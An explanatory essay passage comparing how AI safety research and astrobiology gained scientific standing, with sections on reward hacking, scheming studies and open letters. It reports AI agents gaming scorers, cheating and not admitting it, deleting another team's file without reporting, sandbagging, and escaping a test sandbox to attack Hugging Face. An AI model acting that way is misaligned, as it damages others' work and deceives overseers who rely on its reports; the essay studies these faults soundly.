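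This was boundary-work, but much friendlier than the AAAI panel's. The six researchers cited papers from both institutes and thanked Toby Ord, Daniel Dewey and Holden Karnofsky for discussions. Some of the older fears also remain in the technical passages, where the researchers warn that an agent rewarded by a person might have an incentive to coerce or harm that person to get more reward.

### A robot that earns more by not finishing

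Amodei and colleagues also imagine a cleaning robot that may "intentionally create work so it can earn more reward". If, for example, a robot earned one point for each mess it cleaned, it could earn three points in a room with three messes, or five by making two more and cleaning those too.

Suppose a designer gives a robot one point for each toy it puts in a box. There are 20 toys on the floor, each takes 30 seconds to find and put away, and the robot runs for an hour. If it tidies the room as the designer hopes, it earns 20 points in ten minutes and nothing in the remaining 50. But it could take a toy out of the box, drop it and put it back, which takes only ten seconds because it doesn't have to search for the toy. If it tidies the room first and then does this for 50 minutes, it earns another 300 points, for a total of 320.

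It scores even higher by never tidying the room. Collecting one toy takes 30 seconds, with 3,570 seconds left to drop that toy and collect it again 357 times. It earns 358 points in total and leaves the other 19 toys on the floor.

Simple changes to the reward do not solve the problem. If the designer caps the reward at 20 points, the robot can reach the cap by repeatedly dropping and picking up a single toy for 3 minutes 40 seconds, which is faster than tidying. Deducting a point for each drop removes the gain from this, but the robot might then tip over a shelf if the designer did not count that as dropping. Because such errors have general causes, Amodei and colleagues thought researchers should study those causes instead of blaming each careless designer.

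A better learner would probably discover the trick that a poor one might never find, so greater ability makes a badly written goal more dangerous. This part of the older argument still holds despite the change of scale.

### Measuring the fault in current systems

Companies now use reinforcement learning to train AI agents that write code and operate computers, and these agents also take shortcuts. On 1 December 2026 the AI security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests that includes a reward hacking score for 20 models. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines figures from the tracker with others from the same test, reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

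| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The differences between the top and bottom of the table are too large to be chance, but small differences mean little. For Claude Opus 5.5, Faisal gives an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. It keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them, which also makes it harder for outsiders to check the results.

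Gray Swan's idea of cheating is broader than reward hacking as the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems* described it. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. In the terms of *Concrete Problems*, that is closer to a negative side effect than to reward hacking. The scores therefore measure several related faults, and the toy-dropping robot illustrates only one of them.

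Government testers have also found models cheating. The American standards agency NIST checked how models had solved 40 cybersecurity exercises and found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had used a solution from the internet in three cases, and its o3 model in one. In July 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested five leading models on similar tasks and found that all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked.

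Human and AI testers can both miss a clever cheat. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) addresses this by planting loopholes in coding tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. Amodei and colleagues had suggested much the same method, called "trip wires", ten years earlier, and warned that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trap and avoid it.

### Why research agendas rarely discussed extinction

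Other researchers who feared extinction also wrote about smaller problems. In June 2020, Critch and Krueger reported in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* that they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. The agendas they reviewed included *Concrete Problems* and even one from MIRI with "superintelligence" in its title.

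They suggested four reasons. The survival of humanity concerns so many people, present and future, that it is a hard goal for any single researcher to pursue. Computer scientists did not customarily write about the harm their work might do. Most of the relevant research also applied to smaller problems and was easier to explain in terms of those. Finally, the idea had first become popular through science fiction, which deterred some academics.

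Critch and Krueger called the overlap with smaller problems "a feature, not a bug". As with Russell's value alignment, people who disagreed about extinction could still work together. Some solutions, such as ways to make self-driving cars safer, might also carry over to more powerful systems, but a method that works only on weak systems could give people a false sense of security. They regarded working out which methods would carry over as an important research problem in itself.

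Unlike *Concrete Problems*, their own report named extinction openly. They thought this made discussion more focused, because extinction is more definite than "global catastrophe" and nearly everyone agrees it would be bad. They then considered how each of 29 research directions might help humanity survive, and what harm it might do.

Their four reasons come from two participants rather than a survey. These reasons suggest that the silence about extinction was partly a habit of computer science and partly a response to embarrassment, and that it could have arisen without anyone planning it.

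### What peer-reviewed safety research is about

By the mid-2020s many people associated AI safety mainly with extinction. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) tested that association against the published research. On 1 November 2023 they searched two large academic databases for papers on AI or machine learning with forms of "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords. They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential works, including *Concrete Problems*. After screening the abstracts and then the full texts, they kept 383.

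They sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning errors and unusual cases in the data that cause a system to fail. The second largest dealt with a lack of monitoring, which includes the difficulty of seeing why a neural network made a decision. The smallest group, "undesirable behavior", contained most of the field's original subjects, such as machines that rewrite their own code, take control of their own reward or resist correction. It also included the few papers that directly discussed existential risk. Most of the 383 papers proposed and tested practical methods. The number published each year had grown since 2016.

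Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of the safety work engineers already do on aircraft and medicines. They want people to present it that way because the emphasis on extinction may put off researchers who care about safety but doubt the predictions. They add that existential risk still deserves study.

The result depends a good deal on which papers the search included. A paper on classifying blurred photographs can qualify through the word "robust" if it also mentions a need for safe AI, even if its authors have never heard of MIRI. The review also left out online forums and most preprints (papers posted online before or instead of formal publication), where, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge, much of the writing on extinction appears. Their review shows that AI safety, broadly defined, is mostly ordinary engineering, but it does not show that the people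 who feared extinction had turned to such work.

### Whether the restatement loses the catastrophe

A researcher might eliminate every case of reward hacking in a set of tests and still not know what a machine would do if it could resist correction. A robot that keeps dropping the same toy wastes an hour before its owner switches it off, whereas the machine Bostrom described was frightening because nobody could switch it off.

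Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, makes a related objection to the standards of evidence. Machine learning researchers usually report average performance, so a system that succeeds 99.9% of the time looks excellent, but someone trying to prevent a catastrophe cares about the remaining 0.1%. American aviation regulators aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Navaie thinks the evidence should be stronger when the possible harm is greater, but does not propose the aviation figure for AI because nobody has the accident records needed to calculate it. By Navaie's standard, even the best score in Gray Swan's table is not reassuring, because a model that cheated at that rate in real use would do so in about eight of every thousand tasks.

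The reply is that small failures can be early forms of large ones, and there is now some evidence for this. According to Faisal, Anthropic found in August 2026 that models which had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. Ordinary score-seeking of the kind described in 2016 had led to serious harm, which makes the restated problem look much less trivial. This still doesn't answer Critch and Krueger's question of whether a remedy that works on today's agents will work on stronger ones.

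Other critics find the technical framing too narrow in a different way. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the five problems with real cases, looking for aspects of each failure that the original categories miss. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026). Most agreed that studies of human subjects were valuable, but technical researchers tended to value them less and worked less often with people from other disciplines. The sample came mainly from one conference, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But a field that defines its risks as faults in a program may overlook harms that appear only when people use the program, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

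### Scheming and the ape language studies

Researchers can also read too much into an experiment. By 2025 several groups had reported that AI models were "scheming", or covertly and strategically pursuing goals their developers did not want. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compared this research with earlier attempts to teach language to apes. They worked at the UK's AI Security Institute and did not dismiss the risk.

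In the 1960s the psychologists Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe and taught her 132 signs. When she saw a swan, she signed "water bird". Others reported similar successes, and by 1978 many scientists expected to be able to talk with apes. Herbert Terrace of Columbia University hoped so too, but when he systematically recorded his chimpanzee, Nim, and studied the videos, he found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim's signs. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs of begging, which began "Give orange me give eat orange me". Nim had apparently learned that a stream of signs brought food. After Terrace published his results, funders withdrew from the research.

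Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in the work on scheming, where some of the best-known evidence is anecdotal. In one case, a researcher suggested that OpenAI's GPT-4 use the website TaskRabbit and operated the site for the model. The popular version of the story is that GPT-4 itself hired a worker there and lied to them about being blind.

Many studies also lacked a proper comparison. In one, researchers instructed a model to answer dangerous questions wrongly, and it did. They presented this as evidence that models can hide their abilities, but one would also expect it from a model that follows instructions. In a chess study, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as cheating. But the study's definition of a hack also included unexpected moves, which might have been bad ones.

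Summerfield and colleagues also criticized the studies' theory and language. They objected that researchers often gave a model two conflicting goals in an alarming story about blackmail or shutdown, then treated its choice as a sign of its character. Nobody would have seen a similar conflict over which dessert to recommend as a threat to humanity. One paper used forms of the word "pretending" 137 times, although it is unclear what pretence means for a system that can play any role. As far as they could tell, none of the main studies they discussed had been formally peer reviewed.

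They did not conclude that scheming was impossible or even unlikely in future. They credited the field with sharing its data and code, and said that some researchers had begun to use control conditions and register their plans in advance. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) is a later example, with 17 preregistered experiments on about 20,000 agents. Some of the experiments varied only the label on a teammate's cheat. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled "accepted", and most copied one labelled "rejected". On a new problem, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had seen no earlier work.

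This answers much of the complaint about method, but Vaid measured cheating rather than scheming. An agent can cheat without having a secret plan, just as Nim could ask for oranges without knowing any grammar. Summerfield and colleagues compare Nim's behaviour to reward hacking. Cheating is the more modest problem, but it is easier to study scientifically because researchers can count cheats without deciding what a model believes or wants.

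The comparison with apes is limited, though, because AI models become more capable from one study to the next and chimpanzees did not. A careful study that found no scheming in the models of 2025 would not have ruled it out in those of 2026.

### Forums, preprints and training programmes

Restating the problems in machine learning terms gave safety researchers a way into mainstream journals and conferences, but many then chose not to publish there. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how the field built its own system for training people and sharing results.

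Part of the reason was academics' suspicion of the subject. David Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics thought it "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compared the suspicion to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Speed also mattered, because even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that three months at the frontier of AI was like three years elsewhere. People who expect superhuman AI within a few years may also think they have no time for formal papers. Companies own the most advanced models and can give their staff better access to them than a university can.

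In 2023, safety researchers outside universities had given Krueger less flattering reasons for not writing machine learning papers. They told him that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they did not know how to write such papers, or that they were busy and nobody wanted to write them.

Many AI safety researchers published on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, where a post could get detailed comments within days. Newcomers could train through programmes such as ARENA and MATS, which pairs them with experienced researchers. Applications to MATS grew about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. Donors close to effective altruism provided much of the funding for these programmes.

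Machine learning researchers of all kinds now rely on preprints, so it was not very odd for AI risk researchers to leave the journals. Peer review in the field is also in poor condition, and some overworked reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT. But it was unusual that so much of the discussion took place on forums the community ran itself. To join the Alignment Forum, researchers had to win "significant trust" from existing members, and working on alignment professionally was not enough. LessWrong also hosted posts on transhumanism, so an academic who followed a link to a technical result there could find it beside the ideas that had made the field look strange.

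The field lost outside trust, according to Transformer, because it gave up the credibility that people grant to work that has passed academic checks. Some language-processing researchers complained that newcomers from the safety community ignored their conferences and reinvented existing methods. These are individual complaints, and the article includes no data on how many outsiders shared them or whether more journal papers would have changed their minds.

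A pilot study by Navaie also offers a little evidence that these checks were missing. Of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent replication or outside audit of its main claim, though nine discussed their own limitations. Even allowing for chance in a sample this small, the true share of papers citing such a check is probably below 28%. Navaie did all the coding alone, however.

Independent criticism is hard to find in a field with so few funders. Transformer discloses in the same article that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, which had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI.

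## How astrobiology became a funded science without a confirmed example of its subject

AI risk researchers turned to office robots and coding agents because they had no superintelligence to examine. Biologists interested in life beyond Earth had the same problem around 1960 and dealt with it in much the same way. They still have no confirmed alien organism, and SETI has no signal, but NASA began funding the biologists' work within a year of its founding and has continued ever since.

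### Exobiology and Simpson's objection

The geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who won a Nobel Prize in 1958, founded the field out of worry as much as curiosity. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, he feared that a spacecraft would carry bacteria to the Moon or Mars before anyone had looked for life there, or bring back a germ that people had no immunity to. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Launching a New Science*, he took these fears to the National Academy of Sciences, which published a statement of concern in February 1958.

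Lederberg first used the word "exobiology" in private letters in 1959 and then in *Science* in August 1960. *The Living Universe* (Dick and Strick, 2004), a history of the field, explains that he meant it to cover both research on how life began on Earth and instruments for finding it elsewhere. He reasoned that nobody would know where to look for life without knowing what conditions it needs to begin. The definition also gave the field something to study in a laboratory.

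In 1964 the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson called exobiology a "'science' that has yet to demonstrate that its subject matter exists". He mocked its supporters as ex-biologists and complained that they were taking money from more realistic research. Simpson had a stake in the dispute, since his own kind of evolutionary biology was already losing ground to molecular biology. But he was right that no one had confirmed the existence of life beyond Earth, and that is still the case.

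Gilbert Levin, who was building a device to detect life on Mars, answered that people should judge the field by the questions it could help answer. In 2005 Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand replied, in a passage Wright quotes, that astrophysicists had spent decades looking for black holes before they had compelling evidence of any. Their comparison only partly answers the objection, because physicists had a well-tested theory that allowed for black holes, whereas biologists have no theory of how often life arises.

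NASA began funding exobiology while the argument continued. Its first exobiology grant, in March 1959, was $4,485 for another life detector. By the 1963 financial year it was spending $17.5 million on the life sciences and $3.5 million on medical science, half as much as the National Science Foundation spent on the same areas. Levin was a sanitary engineer without a doctorate who had developed his method to find traces of sewage in water, and NASA officials feared that scientists would not take his device seriously. Norman Horowitz, a biologist at the California Institute of Technology, agreed to join the project "to give it status with the scientific community", as he told Lederberg.

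### Work that did not require an alien

The origin of life was the largest subject that exobiologists could study on Earth. In 1953 Stanley Miller, a graduate student in Chicago, passed sparks through a flask of gases meant to resemble the early atmosphere. Within days this produced amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. His equipment and supplies cost no more than $1,000, which his supervisor paid from other grants. NASA later became the first large funder of origin-of-life research.

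Lederberg's worry about contamination led to a second subject of study, planetary protection. Engineers had to learn how to kill the microbes on a spacecraft without ruining its instruments, and they could check their work by testing for surviving spores.

Other researchers studied organisms in extreme environments to learn what conditions life can tolerate. In 1977 explorers found crabs and giant tubeworms around hot springs 2.5 kilometres down in the Pacific, living in total darkness on food that bacteria made from chemicals. The same year Carl Woese, whose group NASA's exobiology programme had funded since 1975, compared the genetic material of many microbes. He found that some microbes classed as bacteria were as different from other bacteria as bacteria are from plants and animals. Biologists now call them archaea and treat them as one of the main divisions of life, a finding that holds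 whether or not life exists beyond Earth.

Researchers also broke the search into smaller questions. They could ask whether a place was habitable, meaning that it had conditions in which life could survive, such as liquid water. They could also study biosignatures, such as certain gases in an atmosphere, and determine which of these can arise without life. Šekrst (2026), in *Astrobiology and the Transformation of Scientific Epistemology*, shows why the field needed such questions. If a probe found nothing in the ocean under the ice of Europa, a moon of Jupiter, that would not prove Europa is lifeless, because life might exist deeper or in a form the instruments could not recognise. However, a spacecraft can establish how salty the water is.

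NASA's funding could also keep weak work going. Sidney Fox, one of the agency's biggest early grantees, made tiny spheres from heated amino acids and announced that they largely solved the origin of life. Miller thought the chemistry unrealistic from the start. Fox went on to claim that the spheres had "rudimentary consciousness", and by the mid-1980s few of his peers took him seriously. Dick and Strick report that many in the field think he would have lost credibility much sooner without NASA's money.

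### Viking's ambiguous answer

In 1976 two Viking spacecraft landed on Mars with instruments to look for life. The missions cost about $1 billion, including $100 million for the biology experiments. Levin's experiment added a nutrient solution containing radioactive carbon to a soil sample. If microbes consumed the nutrients, they would give off radioactive gas. The gas appeared almost at once. When the lander heated a sample to 160°C before adding the solution, a temperature that would have killed any microbes, no gas appeared.

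By the experiment's criteria, this was a sign of life. But another instrument found no organic compounds in the soil, and living things are made of them. Juan Oró, a biochemist on the mission, proposed that sunlight had produced peroxides in the soil, and that these, rather than organisms, had broken down the nutrients.

Levin recalls asking seven colleagues to each write down, without conferring, a temperature that would distinguish a biological reaction from a chemical one. All of them chose 50°C. The lander then heated a sample to 51°C, and the reaction almost disappeared. At 46°C it fell by 70%. Levin thought this settled the matter, but by his account the others withdrew their answers and said the cause could still be chemical. They had some reason for caution, with only two measurements from a machine on another planet. Harold Klein, who led the biology team, later pointed out that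 the gas had appeared without the usual delay seen when microbes grow, and that a second dose of nutrients produced no more of it. By 1979 almost everyone except Levin and his co-experimenter favoured a chemical explanation.

Exobiology stagnated after Viking, but NASA continued to award about $10 million a year in grants through the 1980s and kept a large exobiology laboratory at its Ames Research Center in California.

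### A threatened laboratory and a Martian rock

The field came to be called "astrobiology" through an effort to save research at NASA's Ames Research Center. In February 1995, with Congress cutting NASA's budget, an internal paper proposed that Ames give up its life and planetary sciences. Bill Berry, who ran the affected departments, drafted what amounted to a plan for closing them. His colleague Lynn Harper persuaded him to argue instead that Ames's mixture of Earth, space and life sciences was a strength if the centre used it to study life in the universe. When they presented this plan in March, NASA's head of space science, Wesley Huntress, disliked the phrase "life in the universe" and suggested "astrobiology". In May NASA gave Ames the lead in the subject.

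In August 1996 a team from NASA's Johnson Space Center announced possible fossils in ALH84001, a meteorite from Mars. The rock contained organic compounds, globules shaped like fossil bacteria, and chains of magnetic crystals like those some bacteria make. Šekrst writes that the interpretation "crumbled under scrutiny", because contamination on Earth and ordinary mineral formation could explain all these features. As with Viking, the critics showed that the evidence did not establish life on Mars, but they did not rule out that Mars had once had it.

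The announcement still helped astrobiology grow, because the public excitement was useful to officials seeking funding. NASA had adopted the subject more than a year earlier, so the announcement can't explain that decision. Astronomers were also finding the first planets around other stars at the time.

In May 1998 NASA chose 11 institutions from 53 proposals to form the NASA Astrobiology Institute, a network of teams that stayed at their own universities and laboratories. They shared about $4 million in the first year and expected $9 million in the next. Bunk's *Astrobiology Makes Debut Under NASA* reports that when the team leaders gathered in June, many had never met before, and nobody had formally adopted a definition of astrobiology. The host institutions added about 40% to NASA's money, according to a figure the National Academies later cited. In 1999 NASA appointed as director Baruch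 Blumberg, a Nobel laureate who had discovered the hepatitis B virus and had no background in exobiology.

NASA's administrator, Daniel Goldin, wanted the institute's budget to reach $100 million a year. "You just wait for the screaming from the physical scientists," he told his advisers. The budget did not reach that level, but by 2002 NASA was spending nearly $50 million a year on astrobiology as a whole. In 2015 it spent $57.5 million, according to *NASA Astrobiology-Strategie kurz vor dem Abschluss*, an account of a congressional hearing. That one year's figure is almost 14 times the total NASA awarded for technosignature research from 1994 through 2024.

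### Microbes in, intelligence out

This gap resulted partly from boundary-work. After Congress cancelled NASA's SETI programme in 1993, the agency's planners described the history of the universe as a chain of events from the Big Bang to the first organisms and "the profusion of life", and left out intelligence. Dick and Strick attribute the omission to Congress, not to a scientific argument. The omission was odd because Harper credited John Billingham, the head of the cancelled SETI programme, with the broad approach that saved Ames. Billingham had always wanted to study life at every scale, including intelligence.

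The 2015 strategy that excluded "traditional SETI" from astrobiology advised researchers studying distant planets to "be aware of the possibility" of technosignatures, but did not invite them to look for any. NASA's annual calls for research proposals from 2015 through 2017 mentioned SETI only to exclude it. Wright and other SETI researchers consider the exclusion arbitrary because astronomers can use the same method to detect oxygen or industrial pollution in a planet's atmosphere, and either could be evidence of life.

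NASA's astrobiology strategy also stated that SETI was well funded by private donors. Wright disputes this, and adds that it has no bearing on whether SETI belongs to astrobiology. He is right on the second point. An agency with limited money may reasonably leave a subject to other funders, but NASA presented this budget decision as a decision about what the science includes.

In June, NASA (2026) released for comment a draft of its next strategy, which now describes technosignatures as "part of a robust astrobiology portfolio", partly because few natural processes convincingly imitate them. The draft does not set policy or commit funding.

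### A scale for claims of life

After Viking, ALH84001 and other disputed discoveries, astrobiologists wanted a way to report a promising result without appearing to claim that they had found alien life. *Call for a framework for reporting evidence for life beyond Earth* (Green, Hoehler and colleagues, 2021), published in *Nature*, proposed seven levels of evidence, now known as the Confidence of Life Detection scale. James Green was NASA's chief scientist at the time, and NASA compared the scale to the one its engineers use to rate how ready a piece of equipment is to fly.

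In *Life on the Edge*, Arthur, Nicholson and Mayne (2025) applied the scale to phosphine, a gas that living things produce on Earth and that astronomers reported on Venus in 2020. The table lists their verdicts alongside a 2025 report of possible dimethyl sulfide on the distant planet K2-18b. On Earth, that gas comes mainly from marine life.

| Level | What scientists must do | Phosphine on Venus | Dimethyl sulfide on K2-18b |
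|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect a signal that life is known to produce | Yes | Yes, as first reported |
| 2 | Rule out contamination and error | Yes, cautiously | No, others dispute the signal |
| 3 | Show that life could produce it in that environment | Yes | Unclear |
| 4 | Show that known non-biological sources are implausible there | Arguably | No |
| 5 | Detect a second, independent signal of life | No | Not reached |
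| 6 | Rule out alternatives that others propose after the announcement | Not reached | Not reached |
| 7 | Observe behaviour that such life should show | Not reached | Not reached |

The K2-18b claim therefore stays at level 1. Better observations might confirm the gas and raise the claim to level 2, but astronomers do not agree on what kind of planet K2-18b is, which makes level 3 hard to judge. Chemists had also shown before the announcement that dimethyl sulfide can form without life, so the claim would currently fail at level 4. The claim about phosphine on Venus does better, although Šekrst is less sure than Arthur and colleagues that the gas is there.

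A higher level does not always mean that life is more likely. Venus is extremely hot and has very little water, so most scientists would still bet on unknown chemistry. The levels record which checks a claim has passed. The probability of life also depends on how common life is in such places and how often lifeless ones give the same signal:

P(life | signal) = P(signal | life) × P(life) / [P(signal | life) × P(life) + P(signal | no life) × P(no life)]

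Suppose one in 1,000 planets of some type is inhabited, all the inhabited ones have a certain gas, and one in 100 of the lifeless ones has it too. Among 100,000 such planets, 100 inhabited and 999 lifeless ones would have the gas, so a planet with the gas would have only a 9% chance of being inhabited. A perfect telescope would not improve that figure. But if chemists showed that the gas appears on just one lifeless planet in 100,000, the chance would rise to about 99%. Arthur and colleagues therefore consider levels 4 to 6 the most important. They also warn that when a team states how unlikely an instrument error is, as the K2-18b team did, the public may mistake that figure for the probability of life.

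Not everyone has adopted the scale. The *Community Report from the Biosignatures Standards of Evidence Workshop* (2022) proposed a broader framework. A National Academies committee found both useful but thought opinion was too divided for everyone to accept any single framework.

### What AI risk research could and could not copy

Astrobiologists and AI risk researchers both gained standing by working on smaller problems with answers that others could check. Woese's work on microbes helped astrobiology in roughly the way that the faults described in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* helped AI risk research, because a sceptic could value the work without accepting the larger claim. The scale is also useful outside astronomy. When Summerfield and colleagues objected that a model in a "scheming" study might only have been following instructions, they were in effect saying that the study had not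 reached level 4.

The two fields differed most in who wanted the work. NASA needed to know how to sterilise the spacecraft it was about to send to other worlds, and what to look for there. It also knew that the public loved the subject. In 1970, ten years after Lederberg's article, the exobiology division at Ames had a scientific staff of sixty. Ten years after its founding, the Singularity Institute still relied on private donations, and no government agency needed an answer to its questions. AI companies later needed some of the answers, but unlike NASA they also sell the systems the researchers assess.

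The fields also cannot share a standard of proof. Astrobiologists accept life as an explanation only after the alternatives fail, and Arthur and colleagues would rather miss many inhabited planets around other stars than make one false announcement, because there are plenty more to search. People who fear an AI catastrophe cannot accept missed warnings as readily.

Planetary protection is astrobiology's closest precedent for what AI risk researchers ask of governments. Joshua Lederberg warned of a "cosmic catastrophe" from alien germs that nobody had seen, and NASA adopted rules for sterilising spacecraft and quarantining samples before it landed people on the Moon in 1969. Lederberg had a Nobel Prize, and he asked NASA to take precautions on its Moon missions, not to cancel them.

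## Open letters, expert surveys and the support of established AI scientists

Joshua Lederberg, who won a Nobel Prize for work on the genetics of bacteria, was concerned about germs on the Moon. Officials who could not assess the risk themselves could see that a serious scientist was worried about it, although his prize was not evidence that the germs existed. AI risk researchers needed supporters with similar scientific standing, and they began to find them in 2014.

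A scientist's support counts as evidence if he or she would have been less likely to give it had the claim been false. An official who reads a signed warning can work out its value like this:

odds after = odds before × P(expert signs | risk is serious) / P(expert signs | risk is not serious)

An official who puts the chance of a serious risk at 10% has odds of 1 to 9. If an expert is four times as likely to sign a letter when the risk is serious, the signature raises the odds to 4 to 9, or about 31%. If the expert would sign either way, the chance stays at 10%. That can happen when the wording is so mild that sceptics agree with it, or when signing is good for the expert's business. Additional signatures also add less evidence when the signers all took their view from the same book, because their judgments aren't independent.

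### Russell and the Puerto Rico letter

In spring 2014 Stuart Russell and three physicists, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, wrote in the press that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. They complained that hardly anyone studied the danger outside a few small institutes such as FHI, CSER and MIRI. The *Independent* put Hawking's name in its headline, although Russell was the only one of the four who worked on AI. Hawking could get the subject into newspapers, but AI researchers who doubted the risk had no reason to defer to a cosmologist and more reason to listen to Russell, who had co-written their textbook.

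In his essay for Edge that November, Russell warned against confident experts with a story from physics. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed atomic power as "moonshine". Within a day, Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story is awkward for a field seeking eminent supporters, because it shows that a leading scientist can be wrong about his own subject.

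Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and others founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014. In January 2015 they brought AI researchers from universities and companies to Puerto Rico to meet people who feared superintelligence. They kept journalists out so that researchers could discuss the subject without appearing in news stories about killer robots.

In the open letter that followed, the signatories called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", explaining that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They did not mention extinction or superintelligence. In an accompanying list of research priorities, Russell, Tegmark and FHI's Daniel Dewey covered the long-term dangers alongside unemployment, self-driving cars and computer security.

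More than 8,000 people eventually signed the open letter. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the three researchers most closely associated with deep learning, the technique behind modern AI. Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who had chaired the sceptical AAAI panel of 2009, also signed, as did Thomas Dietterich, a panel member who had since become the AAAI's president.

Almost any AI researcher could have signed this letter without changing their views, so the signatures are very weak evidence about the chance of a catastrophe. But they did make the subject professionally safer to work on, because a doctoral student could now tell a doubtful supervisor that the AAAI's president wanted more research on it.

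### Musk's grants, the Stanford panel and the Asilomar principles

Elon Musk had been much less guarded in 2014, when he called AI "our biggest existential threat" (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil 2026, *AI going rogue?*). Days after the Puerto Rico meeting he pledged $10 million to FLI for research. In July 2015 FLI announced grants of about $7 million to 37 teams, chosen from nearly 300 applications. Open Philanthropy provided some of the money. The largest grant, $1.5 million, was for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on AI policy under Bostrom, and MIRI received $250,000. But FLI also funded ordinary computer science, including work by Dietterich on detecting anomalies and by Manuela Veloso, another member of the 2009 panel, on machines that can explain their decisions.

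The grants probably did more than the letter to bring in established scientists, because grantees had to produce results on the subject. But applicants did not have to share Musk's fears, and the grantees' reputations are no better evidence of a catastrophic risk than the signatories' are.

Other senior scientists tried to reassure the public. Horvitz and his wife had endowed the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, at Stanford University, to continue the work of the 2009 panel with a new report every few years. AI100's first panel had 17 members, led by Peter Stone of the University of Texas, and considered how AI might affect a typical North American city by 2030. In September 2016 the panel reported "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". It said that nobody had built a machine with long-term goals of its own and that nobody was likely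 to soon.

The panel's conclusion is compatible with the 2015 letter, since a danger can be worth studying before it is imminent. People nevertheless used such statements to settle whether superintelligence was a threat at all. Oren Etzioni, one of the panellists, polled fellows of the AAAI that year on when superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who answered, 67.5% said in more than 25 years and 25% said never. Etzioni concluded that the experts did not think superintelligence was a threat. Russell and Allan Dafoe replied that he had asked only about the date, and that people who expect superintelligence in 30 years may still think it dangerous.

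In January 2017 FLI held a second meeting, at Asilomar, where the 2009 panel had also met. The participants adopted 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of them. Most concerned matters such as privacy, transparency and shared prosperity, but the last few were bolder. One was that, since there was no consensus, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". Others called for planning for catastrophic and existential risks in proportion to their expected impact, and for putting self-improving systems under "strict safety and control measures".

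This was a bigger concession than the 2015 letter. In 2009 the AAAI panel had wanted to tell the public that an intelligence explosion was unlikely, and now more than a thousand AI and robotics researchers, including LeCun, endorsed precautions against something very similar. But the principles did not define "strict" or assign anyone to enforce them. In November 2026 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published a statement against Anthropic's work on self-improving AI, *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement*. Companies had been able to support safety in general while disagreeing with FLI about what it required.

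### The warnings of 2023

On 22 March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, FLI published a letter whose signatories called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. They asked whether people should create "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". More than 30,000 people signed, including Bengio, Russell, Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

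The letter did not specify how to measure whether a system was more powerful than GPT-4, or how anyone would check. No major laboratory paused. Musk had set up an AI company that month, so a pause by the leading laboratories would have helped him catch up. Hinton did not sign, and LeCun publicly rejected the idea.

Hinton resigned from Google in May so he could speak freely about the dangers. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) notes that he was then the most cited researcher in computer and cognitive science. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Bengio and LeCun, and he later won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics.

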